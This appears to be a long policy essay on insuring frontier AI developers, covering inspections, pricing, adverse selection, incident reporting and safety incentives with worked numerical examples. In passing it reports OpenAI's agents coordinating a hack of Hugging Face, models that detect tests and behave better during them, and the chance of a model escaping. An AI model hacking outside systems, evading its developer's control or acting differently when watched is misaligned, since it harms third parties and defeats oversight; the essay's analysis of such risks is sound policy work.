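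Insurers would also have to update premiums as developers' safeguards change. Rein and Kaufman assessed OpenAI's system as it stood on July 21, leaving out changes then in progress, and published their findings three months later. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that insurers reassess a developer whenever it makes a significant change, such as starting a new frontier training run or releasing a model's weights for anyone to download. The existing policy would continue to cover smaller updates.

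Anthropic has also allowed this kind of inspection. METR (2026) spent three weeks testing some of its internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. Outsiders can also investigate after an incident. Over several days in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood.

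Developers took part in these exercises voluntarily, but an insurer could make participation a condition of cover. The insurer would probably not want to hold every detail of the results, since a full list of weaknesses in a developer's defenses would help attackers. A trusted evaluator could keep the technical report and give the insurer a summary score.

Access could lower a premium even if it did not make the developer any safer. A cautious insurer that thought C's yearly chance of an accident might be as high as 5 percent would price for an expected loss of $100 million. An inspection that ruled out anything above 1 percent would reduce that to $20 million. Weil describes the extra charge for ambiguity as a tax on opacity, which developers can reduce by making their systems easier to evaluate.

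### Would insurers do the work?

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw on the history of cyber insurance to explain why they doubt that insurers will price AI safety this carefully. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market, in the hope that insurers would discover which security measures worked and reward clients for adopting them. The market grew, but according to Schwarcz and Wolff it has done little to improve security.

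Cyber insurers have had trouble telling one client's risk from another's. Many attacks went unreported, and attackers changed their methods, so old data was a poor guide to new losses. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise. Insurers mostly used questionnaires instead of technical inspections, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers based prices on a client's revenue and industry. That may be enough to keep an insurer solvent, but it means clients can't lower their premiums by improving their security.

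Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same to happen with AI, where technical assessment is even harder and there is less agreement about which safeguards work. They also expect competition to discourage careful assessment, because insurers trying to win clients in a growing market would rather not spend money on it.

The cost of assessment matters less for frontier developers than for small businesses, which buy many of the cyber policies sold. At the prices insurers quoted to Trout, a $300 million policy would bring in at least $18 million a year in premiums. A three-week review by two people, like the one at OpenAI, would use less than 6 percent of that if it cost $1 million. Competition could still be a problem, because an insurer that asked fewer questions might attract the developers with the most to hide.

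Some evidence also suggests that cyber insurers can tell clients apart. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security. They also find that the best-performing quarter of large cyber insurers consistently pay out a smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market as a whole, by an average of 29 percent over eight years. Part of that gap must be luck, because ranking insurers by their results favors the lucky ones. But the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points during the ransomware surge, as one would expect if some insurers had chosen or advised their clients better.

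Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic and predict that insurance explicitly covering AI will grow as cyber insurance did. But that growth would not answer Schwarcz and Wolff's objection. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can build a profitable market with crude prices, and doubt only that it will make anyone safer.

Trout argues that even if insurers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, their premiums will rise with the amount of risky activity. A developer that expands would pay more, and so would have a reason to ask whether the expansion was worth it. Trout also argues that insurers can improve on these crude prices, because testing a live AI system costs little compared with testing a nuclear reactor, and because cyber insurers have begun to scan their clients' systems continuously instead of relying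 on an annual questionnaire.

Charging by activity would put some pressure on the industry as a whole, but it amounts to a uniform premium, because every developer pays the same rate per unit of size. Suppose the premium depends on how much computing power a developer uses. A developer could halve its premium by halving its computing, but spending $5 million on safeguards that halve the danger of each unit of computing would not lower the premium at all. Trout accepts that insurers who ignore precautions lose a key tool for encouraging them.

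The usual measures of activity also work poorly for frontier developers. The developers are all in the same industry, so pricing by industry can't distinguish them. Revenue may miss some of the most dangerous activity, because a model still in testing earns nothing but could still escape. METR's inspections at OpenAI and Anthropic looked at agents working inside the company. The computing power used for training, which Weil suggests as one factor in the premium, would capture more of this risk, as would the amount of work a developer gives its own agents.

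### Gaming the tests

Once a test score affects the premium, developers have a reason to raise the score in the cheapest way they can. If passing lowers the premium by $10 million a year, a developer might spend $2 million training its model on similar questions, which would leave the model just as dangerous in situations the test did not cover. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave better during the test. Insurers can change the tests often and run them without notice, but this makes a developer's scores harder to compare from one year to the next.

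An insurer can also threaten not to pay if a developer gave false answers. This works well when only the policyholder would suffer from the refusal. In liability insurance, the victims would suffer too, especially if the developer could not pay them. The insurer could instead pay the victims and then try to recover the money from the developer, but a developer bankrupted by the same disaster would have little left to pay.

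Evaluators may be lenient even if nobody cheats. In several American proposals, and in a pilot program that Connecticut has enacted, private organizations approved by the government would certify AI developers. Weil, a law professor who also contributed to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that judge them. Companies that issued securities before the 2008 financial crisis could similarly shop around for a favorable credit rating. Weil argues that if insurers hired the evaluators instead, the evaluators would answer to a company that loses money when their evaluations are wrong.

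Weil concedes that this stops working for the largest disasters. An insurer with a $2 billion policy limit owes $2 billion whether the damage is $2 billion or $200 billion, so it gains nothing from estimating the chance of the larger loss separately. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and rely on public oversight for the risks that premiums don't reflect.

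The government could also supply evidence that no private evaluator has. Trout and colleagues suggest that it share summary scores from classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

### The price of reporting an incident

Records of small incidents could make experience rating much more useful, but charging for those incidents would discourage developers from reporting them. In the example with 100 small incidents for every disaster, each report would raise a developer's premium by about $2.6 million a year, or nearly $13 million in total if the insurer looks back over five years. A developer could avoid that charge by preventing the incident or by not reporting it.

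Fear of lawsuits can also make risk harder to assess. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that insurers may avoid collecting detailed records because people suing their clients could obtain them. Trout describes cases in cyber insurance where lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This helped the client's defense in court but made it harder for the client to prevent another attack.

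State laws will require developers to disclose some of this information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

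Insurers will be able to read the published frameworks, but each is a developer's own account of its safeguards. The incident reports go to state officials, so an insurer would probably have to demand copies as a condition of cover. The audits in Illinois should be more useful, although an audit can confirm that a developer follows its procedures without showing how much risk remains.

Penalties may be too small to deter developers from hiding incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that the California law limits financial penalties to $1 million. In the example above, a developer would save about 13 times that amount by concealing one incident, if its insurer never found out.

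An insurer could avoid much of this conflict by not raising a developer's premium for reporting incidents. It could instead raise the premium when the developer fails to report an incident or to fix its cause, and lower it when inspectors find that the reporting system works. The insurer would lose some of the statistical value of incident counts but would be more likely to learn about the incidents.

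### Sharing data while charging different prices

An insurer with a few clients will be slow to learn how their risks differ, even if the clients are honest. Insurers can learn faster by pooling their data, which doesn't require them to pool losses or charge the same prices.

Anesthesia is the best-known example. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the Closed Claims Project. Insurers contributed confidential claim records, and the project studied them to find out what had gone wrong and recommend safer practices. Trout and colleagues report that doctors who adopted those practices paid premiums 15 to 25 percent lower. Every insurer could use the lessons from the combined records, but each doctor's premium still depended on that doctor's own practices.

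Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, while the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 to 32 percent. Monitoring equipment also improved in those years, so the project was not responsible for the whole decline. Its claims records also didn't show how many operations went well. An insurer of AI developers would need usage data as well as records of failures to work out how often things go wrong.

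Fire insurers share information in a similar way. The Insurance Services Office, which provides data and ratings to insurers, scores American communities from 0 to 105.5 on their ability to put out fires. Many insurers use these scores to set their own prices, and charge less in communities with better scores. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a comparable, hypothetical score for AI agents, based on their safeguards, monitoring, test results and management, much as nuclear insurers rate each plant's engineering.

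Pooling data would help an insurer by showing which precautions go with fewer losses across the whole group. If the combined data showed that developers with thorough monitoring had half as many serious incidents, the insurer could offer a new client with thorough monitoring a lower price before that client had any record. Pooling would not lengthen any one developer's own record, so Z, the weight given to that record in credibility theory, would stay small.

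Insurers have often preferred to keep their claims data to themselves. Major cyber insurers did not form a data-sharing partnership, CyberAcuView, until 2021. Trout and colleagues say that antitrust law allows American insurers to pool claims data, but that insurers are reluctant to do so because they compete with one another. They argue that insurers will gain less from keeping AI data secret because it goes out of date within months. The government could also require insurers to share data, as the US Treasury does when it collects data on terrorism insurance.

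Confidentiality will be harder to protect than it was in anesthesia, where a malpractice claim with the doctor's name removed could have come from any of thousands of doctors. With only five developers, a description of an incident might identify the company even without its name, and rivals, journalists and lawyers would have reasons to work it out. A trusted third party might have to hold the shared database's full reports and give insurers only the general patterns.

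## Would one price for all drive the safer developers away?

A uniform premium of $20 million gives developer A, whose expected loss is $4 million, a reason to leave the pool. If A left, the premium would have to rise, and B might leave next. Whether this happens depends on how much developers know about their own risk and on what they could do instead of paying.

### How a pool unravels

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates this process with the used-car market. Sellers know whether their cars are good, but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits the average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the average quality and then the price. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, trade can stop altogether, even though some buyers would pay more than the going price for the cars that owners want to sell.

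Adverse selection in insurance requires that buyers can predict their own losses better than the insurer can and use this knowledge when deciding whether to buy. A rule that forces the insurer to charge everyone the same price has a similar effect to buyers knowing more, because it prevents the insurer from using what it knows.

Suppose each of the five developers will pay up to 1.5 times its own expected loss, ignoring running costs and capital for now. At a premium of $20 million, A leaves, because it would pay at most $6 million. The other four have an average expected loss of $24 million, so the insurer must charge each of them that much to break even. B would pay at most $15 million, so it leaves too, perhaps at the same time as A, since $20 million was already too much for it. The premium then rises to $28.7 million, which C, D and E will all pay, so they stay in the pool.

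| Developers in the pool | Break-even premium | Most that the safest member would pay | Multiple of its expected loss needed to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | $20 million | A: $6 million | 5.0 |
| B, C, D, E | $24 million | B: $15 million | 2.4 |
| C, D, E | $28.7 million | C: $30 million | 1.43 |
| D, E | $33 million | D: $45 million | 1.1 |
| E | $36 million | E: $54 million | 1.0 |

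If no developer would pay more than its expected loss, C would leave at a price of $28.7 million and D at $33 million. Only E would remain, paying its individual premium.

Such complete collapses seem to be rare. Siegelman (2004), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, found one well-documented case, at Harvard University. Harvard offered its employees an expensive health plan that let them choose their own doctors, along with several cheaper plans. When the university made employees pay more of the difference in price, younger and healthier people left the expensive plan for other plans. Enrollment in the expensive plan fell by about 75 percent in three years, its premiums rose nearly fivefold, and it eventually closed. Nearly all the employees still had health insurance.

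### Sorting developers with a menu

An insurer that can't observe each developer's risk can offer several policies and learn about that risk from which one the developer chooses. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, showed how this works when customers know their chance of an accident and insurers don't. Safer customers are more willing to accept partial cover for a lower price, because they are less likely to need the cover they give up.

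Suppose an insurer knows that one of its two clients has A's risk and the other has E's, but not which is which. It offers full cover of $2 billion for $36 million, E's expected loss. E values that cover at $54 million, so it gains $18 million by buying. The insurer also wants to sell a policy at A's fair rate, but E would buy that policy too if it offered full cover for $4 million. The insurer must therefore add a retention large enough to deter E.

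The retention has to be about $1.28 billion. The policy then pays up to $720 million and costs about $1.4 million. E would value this cover at $19.4 million, so buying it would gain E $18 million, no more than it gains from full cover. A buys the smaller policy and gets little more than a third of the cover it wanted.

E gains nothing from A's lack of full cover. If E admitted that it was the riskier client, it would still pay $36 million, and A could have full cover for $4 million. A reliable test of both developers would have the same result. E would therefore have no financial reason to resist testing if the alternative were this menu, but it would if the alternative were a uniform premium, because testing would then raise its premium by $16 million a year.

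Large retentions are a poor way to sort developers that can't pay them. A developer with $500 million in assets could lose at most $500 million, whether its retention was $500 million or $1.28 billion, so its willingness to accept the larger one is weak evidence that it is safe. If it caused an accident, its victims would bear much of the loss. The insurer could instead offer a lower price to developers that accept inspections. Trout cites an American study in which safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount.

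Rothschild and Stiglitz also assume that each customer buys only one policy. If E could buy the cheap policy from several insurers, it could get full cover at A's rate. In *Revisiting Rothschild-Stiglitz*, Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko drop this assumption and let customers and insurers decide what to disclose. With two types of customer, both buy the same basic cover at a pooled price, and the riskier type buys more at a price that reflects its own risk. A competitive market can therefore combine uniform and individual prices.

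These models are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that a market may have no stable set of policies, particularly when there are few risky customers or the two groups are similar. Their model also covers only risks that an insurer can diversify, and they name nuclear war, floods and plagues as examples that an insurer can't. A failure that hit several AI developers at once would be another such risk.

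### Do developers know their own risk?

Trout and colleagues expect adverse selection to be a serious problem for AI insurance because clients know so much more than insurers. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar ability made by different companies. The results varied widely, apparently because the companies' safeguards differed. An insurer that looked only at the models' abilities would miss this difference in safeguards, but each developer knows which ones it has built.

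But a developer that knows its safeguards may still not know its yearly chance of a $2 billion accident. Siegelman describes a review of 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical models. The experts usually had more information, but they did clearly better in only 6 percent of the studies. The models did better in 47 percent, and the two were about equal in the rest. This doesn't help AI insurers much, since they have no past catastrophes from which to build a statistical model. The developers don't have any either, and outside testers found new vulnerabilities at both OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks.

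If neither insurers nor developers can tell which developers are safer, a uniform premium is stable. Suppose all five developers believe they have the average 1 percent chance of an accident. Each would pay up to $30 million, so all would stay in the pool at a premium of $20 million. If a public evaluation then showed that A's chance was only 0.2 percent, A would want to leave. Better evidence about risk can therefore break up the pool.

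Developers may also think they are safer than they are. In a survey that Siegelman cites, 46 percent of American drivers placed themselves among the safest 20 percent. If every developer believed its risk was half its true level, each would pay at most three-quarters of its true expected loss. Nobody would then buy insurance at either a uniform premium or an individual one.

### When the cautious buy more cover

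Safer buyers are usually the ones who drop out, but overconfidence could reverse this pattern if the riskiest developers are the most overconfident. Trout argues that optimistic, overconfident founders tend to buy too little insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* adds that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the danger, because they were willing to build powerful systems fastest. A more cautious company might both spend heavily on safety and want a lot of insurance.

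Siegelman calls this "propitious selection" and gives an example with two groups of people, who each have wealth of 100 and would lose all of it in an accident. People in the safer group have a 20 percent chance of an accident and those in the riskier group a 60 percent chance, so the pooled premium is 40. This is twice the expected loss of someone in the safer group, but people in that group are so averse to risk that they would pay up to 59.

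Some insurance markets do seem to work this way. Siegelman reports that people with life insurance die at lower rates than people without it, even after accounting for smoking and income. In Britain, 4.8 percent of all credit cards were lost or stolen each year, compared with 2.7 percent of insured cards. People who spent more on preventive health care were more likely to buy long-term care insurance and less likely to enter a nursing home. A later review, *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011), reports that researchers have found adverse selection in some markets, no sign of it in others, and the reverse in a few.

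Reversed selection would be good for an AI insurer but not necessarily for the public. Suppose A, B and C are cautious enough to pay $20 million, while D and E are so confident in their own safety that they would pay at most a quarter of their true expected losses. D and E leave, and the premium falls to $11.3 million, still more than either would pay. The insurer keeps three good clients, but the two uninsured developers account for 66 percent of the expected harm.

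It is unclear which pattern would apply to frontier developers. The evidence comes mostly from individuals, and those who are cautious about money may also be cautious about their health or driving. A rich company has less reason to fear a $2 billion loss, however careful its engineers are. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that safer customers never gain from pooling if they care only about average costs. To stay in the pool, A would have to pay five times its expected loss. A small, cautious developer that a single claim could bankrupt might conceivably do that, but Alphabet or Microsoft probably would not.

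### What compulsory cover changes

A law requiring every developer to buy insurance would stop A from going without it and bring in overconfident developers like D and E. But the uniform premium would be no fairer to A, which would still pay $16 million a year more than its expected loss. That overpayment would subsidize riskier developers, which, unlike sick people in a health plan, have some control over their risk.

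The subsidy is small for the largest companies. A payment of $16 million is about 0.01 percent of the $131 billion Anthropic has on hand. The full $20 million premium would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million a year, which was Trout's estimate for Cohere in mid-2025. For small developers, a premium that ignores size could be a bigger problem than one that ignores risk.

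Courts have accepted uniform prices partly because leaving was difficult. In *Los Angeles Department of Water & Power v. Manhart*, a 1978 case that Siegelman discusses, the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer had illegally discriminated by charging women more for their pensions because women live longer on average. The Court was not worried that men would abandon the plan, because they would have had to quit their jobs to do so. A law could similarly make insurance a condition of selling frontier AI in a country, so that a developer could avoid the premium only by giving up its customers there.

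If the law set only a minimum amount of cover, adverse selection could still occur above it. Suppose the law requires $500 million of cover, and the insurer charges everyone the same rate per dollar. A and B buy the minimum, while C, D and E buy the full $2 billion. The break-even rate rises from 1 percent of the limit to about 1.28 percent, because the riskier developers now hold most of the cover. A pays $6.4 million for a policy with an expected cost of $1 million. The insurer could prevent this by charging a uniform rate for the minimum and individual rates for anything more, much as in the model by Stiglitz and colleagues.

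### The remaining ways out

If the law accepted pure captives, the largest developers could comply by insuring themselves. Trout notes that a captive also saves its parent an outside insurer's markup and lets it share less information. The developers that left the pool would then be the richest, whether or not they were the safest.

Developers that leave the pool could raise everyone else's premium even if they were riskier than average. The five developers pay $40 million each, including the cost of $2 billion in capital. If C and D, with expected losses of $20 million and $30 million, switched to captives, the average expected loss in the pool would fall to $16.7 million. But the remaining three would split the $100 million yearly cost of capital that five had shared, so their premium would rise to $50 million each. Trout's proposed mandate would not allow developers to use pure captives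 for this kind of cover.

Moving abroad would not help a developer if the law applied to everyone who sold frontier AI in the United States, and few large companies would give up the American market to save $16 million a year. A developer might find it easier to stay just below the law's size or capability threshold for frontier developers.

Some developers might never join the pool. A foreign company that publishes its model's weights for free download may have no American customers, offices or assets, so an American law would be hard to enforce against it. The pool would not cover harm from its model, and victims might have nobody else to sue. The government could instead require insurance from the businesses that run such models, but it would then have to regulate many more companies and could not count every private copy.

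### How rival insurers pick off the safer members

Compulsory insurance does not prevent developers from changing insurers. As at Harvard, everyone could remain insured while the pool lost its safest members.

A rival could attract the safer developers without knowing which ones they were. Setting capital costs aside again, suppose the pool sells $2 billion of cover for $20 million, and the law allows smaller policies. A rival offers $1.5 billion of cover for $13 million. If the developers still value cover at 1.5 times its expected payout, A and B switch, because the $7 million saving is worth more to them than the extra $500 million of cover. C, D and E stay because the extra cover is worth more to them than the saving. The rival collects $26 million against expected losses of $10.5 million, and the pool's break-even premium rises to $28.7 million. Rothschild and Stiglitz used the same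 reasoning to show that no single pooled policy can last in a competitive market with both safer and riskier customers.

The cost of capital makes it harder for a small rival pool to draw the safer developers away. In the full pool, each developer pays $40 million. If A and B set up their own pool with $2 billion in capital, they would pay $57 million each. A pool of A, B and C would cost each member $44.7 million, and even a pool of everyone except E would cost each member $41 million. The safer developers would therefore pay more if they broke away, although they subsidize E in the full pool.

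The greater threat comes from large insurers that could back A's policy with capital they already hold against hurricanes and car accidents. Such an insurer might charge A $10 million and still make a profit. If it also attracted B, the other three developers would have to pay $62 million each.

Large insurers currently charge far too much to draw A out of the pool. At the rates they quoted to Trout, $2 billion of cover would cost at least $120 million, or three times the pool's premium. But part of that price is a charge for ambiguity, which should shrink as insurers get better at evaluating developers. Better evaluation would also help them recognize that A is safer. A uniform premium is therefore easiest to sustain while nobody can measure the developers' risks well.

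To keep a uniform premium, a government could give one insurer a monopoly. It could also allow competition but make insurers with safer clients compensate those with riskier ones, as some countries do in health insurance. To calculate those payments, it would need an estimate of each developer's risk, the same estimate an insurer needs to charge individual premiums.

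## How does each way of pricing change what a developer spends on safety?

So far, each of the five developers has had a fixed chance of causing a disaster. Real developers can lower their risk by spending on safety, and some ways of pricing give them more reason to do so than others.

Suppose developer D could cut its yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 1.5 percent to 0.75 percent by spending $8 million a year on closer monitoring of its AI agents. All figures in this example are invented. The monitoring would reduce the expected harm from $30 million a year to $15 million, which is worth spending $8 million on, but D will compare the $8 million only with what D itself would save.

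### What D saves under each arrangement

If D has no insurance and owns $1 billion, an accident costs it $1 billion, because it can't pay the rest. Halving the chance saves D $7.5 million a year, so it turns the monitoring down. It would need assets of about $1.07 billion for the monitoring to pay for itself. (This assumes that D cares only about its average costs.)

With full cover at an individual premium, D saves $15 million a year, as long as the insurer lowers the premium once the monitoring is in place. D adopts the monitoring and comes out $7 million ahead.

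In a pool that divides its costs equally, the monitoring lowers total expected losses from $100 million to $85 million, and each member's share from $20 million to $17 million. D saves $3 million and its four rivals together save $12 million, so D declines the monitoring. The pool's capital costs stay the same because it still needs $2 billion to survive one accident.

D's motive is weaker because the pool splits losses equally. If the pool instead divides losses in proportion to each member's expected loss, and recalculates the shares when D becomes safer, D saves the full $15 million. Without recalculation, D keeps paying 30 percent of all losses and saves only $4.5 million.

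A pool could also charge a blend of the two prices. If w is the individual part of the price, D adopts the monitoring when

15w + 3(1 − w) ≥ 8.

The individual part must therefore be at least 5/12 of the price, or about 42 percent.

A large retention would have the same effect. Suppose D pays the first R million dollars of its own loss, and the pool divides the rest equally. D adopts the monitoring when

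0.0075 × [R + (2,000 − R) ÷ 5] ≥ 8,

which means that R must be at least about $833 million. D must also be able to pay that much. If it owned only $500 million, it would save about $5.5 million a year and decline, even if it paid its share of the pool's costs in advance. A law could require developers to hold enough assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may shut out companies with few assets that ought to be allowed to operate.

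### Requiring the precaution

The pool could instead refuse to cover D unless it adopts the monitoring. The monitoring would cost $8 million and save the members together $15 million a year. But D itself would be $5 million worse off, so it would have reason to object unless the others shared the cost or accepted similar requirements.

If all five developers had D's level of risk and could each halve it for $8 million, none would do so alone, because it would save them only $3 million. If the pool required all five to do it, each would spend $8 million and save $15 million.

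Insurers already set conditions like this. Trout notes that cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication, and suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads.

An insurer needs to know less to set a condition than to set an individual price. It has to check that the monitoring is in place and be fairly confident that the monitoring is worth the cost, but it doesn't need to know whether D's chance of an accident is 1.5 percent or 3 percent.

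The drawback is that some developers will spend more on precautions than the precautions save. Suppose the monitoring would halve the risk at any of the original five developers, for $8 million each. It would save $2 million at A, $5 million at B, $10 million at C, $15 million at D and $18 million at E. With individual premiums, only C, D and E would adopt it, spending $24 million to prevent $43 million of losses. If the pool required it of all five, they would spend $40 million to prevent $50 million. The net gain would be $10 million instead of $19 million, but the pool wouldn't need to know which developers were safest.

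A condition can also commit a developer to an expensive method. If D's engineers found a way to halve the risk for $4 million, they could use it under an individual premium, but not under a rule that specified the $8 million system.

| Arrangement | What D saves a year | Does D adopt the monitoring? | What the insurer must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, $1 billion in assets | $7.5 million | No | There is no insurer |
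| Full cover, fixed premium | Nothing | No | Nothing about D's precautions |
| Equal shares of the pool's costs | $3 million | No | The pool's losses |
| Individual premium | $15 million | Yes | The monitoring, and how much it lowers D's risk |
| Blend, 42% individual | $8 million | Barely | The same as for an individual premium |
| Equal shares above an $833 million retention | $8 million | Barely | D's losses, and whether D can pay the retention |
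| Equal shares, with monitoring required | $3 million | Yes, to keep its cover | Whether the monitoring is in place, and roughly whether it is worth the cost |

### When a company can't pay for the harm it causes

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the general theory behind several of these results. In its model, companies can reduce the chance of an accident by taking care, but may not own enough to pay for the harm an accident causes. If the law makes them buy full insurance and insurers can observe their care, they take the efficient amount of care. If insurers can't observe it, the companies take none, because their premium is the same however much care they take.

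In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $200 million in assets runs a nuclear plant that could cause $1 billion of harm. Without insurance, the utility might pay for extra inspections and better training to protect its assets. If it had to buy $1 billion of cover from an insurer that couldn't tell whether it had taken these precautions, it might not pay for them. Compulsory insurance can therefore make a company less careful than it would be without insurance.

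Shavell expects insurers to find behavior harder to observe than equipment. It would probably be easier for an insurer to confirm that an AI developer's monitoring software was running than to tell whether the staff took its alerts seriously.

An equal-share pool weakens the incentive to spend on safety most for the richest developers. Without insurance, a developer with more than $2 billion in assets would save the full $15 million by adopting the monitoring, so it would already have done so. Joining the pool would cut that saving to $3 million. In this example, only developers with less than $400 million in assets would have more reason to be careful in the pool than without insurance.

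These calculations assume strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose a court would find D negligent without the monitoring but not liable with it. Even with $1 billion and no insurance, D would then adopt the monitoring, because it would save 1.5 percent of $1 billion, or $15 million a year. Any developer with more than about $533 million would do the same.

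This works only if the courts know which precautions a developer should take. According to Trout, courts in practice mostly compare a company with the rest of its industry, so D might escape liability if no other developer had adopted the monitoring. Trout adds that one insurer covering the whole industry could have a reason to keep the industry's standard where it is, because a higher standard would expose its other clients to more claims. Under negligence, such an insurer would push developers below the standard to meet it but might not try to raise it.

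### Free riding in a group of five

When the pool splits its costs equally, D pays the full price of its monitoring but gets only a fifth of the benefit. Economists study this problem in teams whose members share what they produce. In *Moral hazard in teams*, Border (2004) describes the basic setting, where members can observe the team's total output but not each other's effort.

Holmstrom (1982) concluded in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that an outsider can solve the problem by setting rewards and penalties that don't add up to the team's actual result. For the pool, this would mean charging every member $2 billion after any accident. D would then save $15 million by halving its risk, but the five developers would together pay $10 billion for a $2 billion loss. The extra $8 billion would have to go to someone outside the pool, because refunding it would restore the equal shares.

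Few developers would agree to that, and D could not pay its $2 billion. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) also shows that Holmstrom's remedy does not generally work when the members dislike risk.

An AI pool would seldom need such a drastic remedy, because it would usually know whose system caused an accident and could charge that developer more. The problem would be harder if agents from several companies caused the harm together and nobody could separate their contributions.

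A small pool also has less free riding. D keeps a fifth of the benefit in a pool of five, but in a pool of 100 it would keep a hundredth, or $150,000 a year. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) similarly found that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when an employer sees only their joint output. Because there are so few frontier developers, their losses are harder to spread, but each has a larger stake in its own safety.

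Safety research creates a different free-rider problem, which individual premiums don't solve. Suppose an $8 million-a-year research program would lower every developer's risk by 10 percent. It would save the five developers $10 million a year in total but save D only $3 million, so D would not pay for it even with an individual premium. An insurer covering all five could fund the research and still save money.

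American car insurers have done something similar by jointly funding an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Trout thinks an insurer covering the whole AI industry might fund research on dangerous capabilities and on controlling untrustworthy agents. But it would have little reason to fund entirely new ways of building AI, because these would not make its clients' existing systems safer.

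### How one developer's disaster hurts the others

A disaster at D would cost its rivals more than their share of the insurance claim, because customers and governments might turn against the whole industry. Suppose each of the four rivals would lose $1 billion in business. Halving D's risk would then save each rival $7.5 million a year, in addition to the $3 million it saves through the equal-share pool.

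An investor-owned insurer doesn't pay for the lost business, so the precaution would save it only $15 million a year in claims. It would have no financial reason to require a precaution that cost D $20 million. A pool owned by the developers would have a reason, because its members would save $45 million a year. They would also have more reason than an investor-owned insurer to check whether D was taking the precaution.

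The same motive can lead members to hide problems. Trout describes how American nuclear plant owners came to see themselves as "hostages of each other" after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed the two to settle. AI developers in a pool might similarly want D to fix its monitoring but keep the failure quiet.

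Shared costs may not be enough to make rivals watch one another. American nuclear operators became liable for part of the cost of each other's largest accidents in 1975, but according to Trout, they did not set up effective self-regulation until after Three Mile Island. AI developers may have even less reason to protect each other, because a scandal that damaged only D could send customers to its rivals.

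A developer's motive to take precautions can also depend on whether other developers take them. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) found that when the parties are identical, there are often two stable outcomes, one in which everyone invests in protection and one in which nobody does.

To see how this could happen with AI, suppose each of five developers has a 10 percent chance over the next decade of causing a disaster that shuts down the whole industry. A shutdown would cost every developer $10 billion in future profits. Each can spend $800 million to eliminate its own chance of causing one.

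| Rivals that have not taken the precaution | What a developer saves by taking it |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion |
| 1 | $900 million |
| 2 | $810 million |
| 3 | $729 million |
| 4 | $656 million |

The saving shrinks because the industry can be shut down only once, and a developer gains nothing from its precaution if a rival causes the shutdown anyway. The precaution is worth $800 million to a developer if all its rivals have taken it too, but not if none of them have.

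If two developers take the precaution, the other three will follow, because each then has only two unprotected rivals and would save $810 million by taking it. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives general conditions for this kind of tipping when the parties differ. In this example, an insurer could get all five developers to take the precaution by making it a condition of cover for two of them. No developer would want to drop the precaution afterward, whereas D would stop its $8 million monitoring as soon as the equal-share pool stopped requiring it.

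The effect is much weaker when disasters are unlikely. If each developer had a 1 percent chance of causing a shutdown, four unprotected rivals would reduce the value of the precaution by only about 4 percent. Tipping matters most when the risk is high or when an attacker can use one developer's weakness to reach the others.

### When insurance reduces harm on balance

Insurance can bring companies closer to the efficient level of care than they would be without it, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect, or move them further from it, which Trout calls a net hazard effect. Which effect occurs depends on how far short of efficient care companies fall before they buy insurance, how much moral hazard the cover creates, and how much insurers do to counteract that hazard. If companies already took the efficient amount of care, insurance could not improve on it.

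Without insurance, D would save $7.5 million from monitoring worth $15 million. Full cover removes that saving, so the insurer has to replace it with a lower premium. If the insurer recognized only half of the monitoring's true effect, it would cut D's premium by $7.5 million, giving D the same incentive as it had without insurance. The insurer would have to recognize more than half to make D more careful than it would be uninsured.

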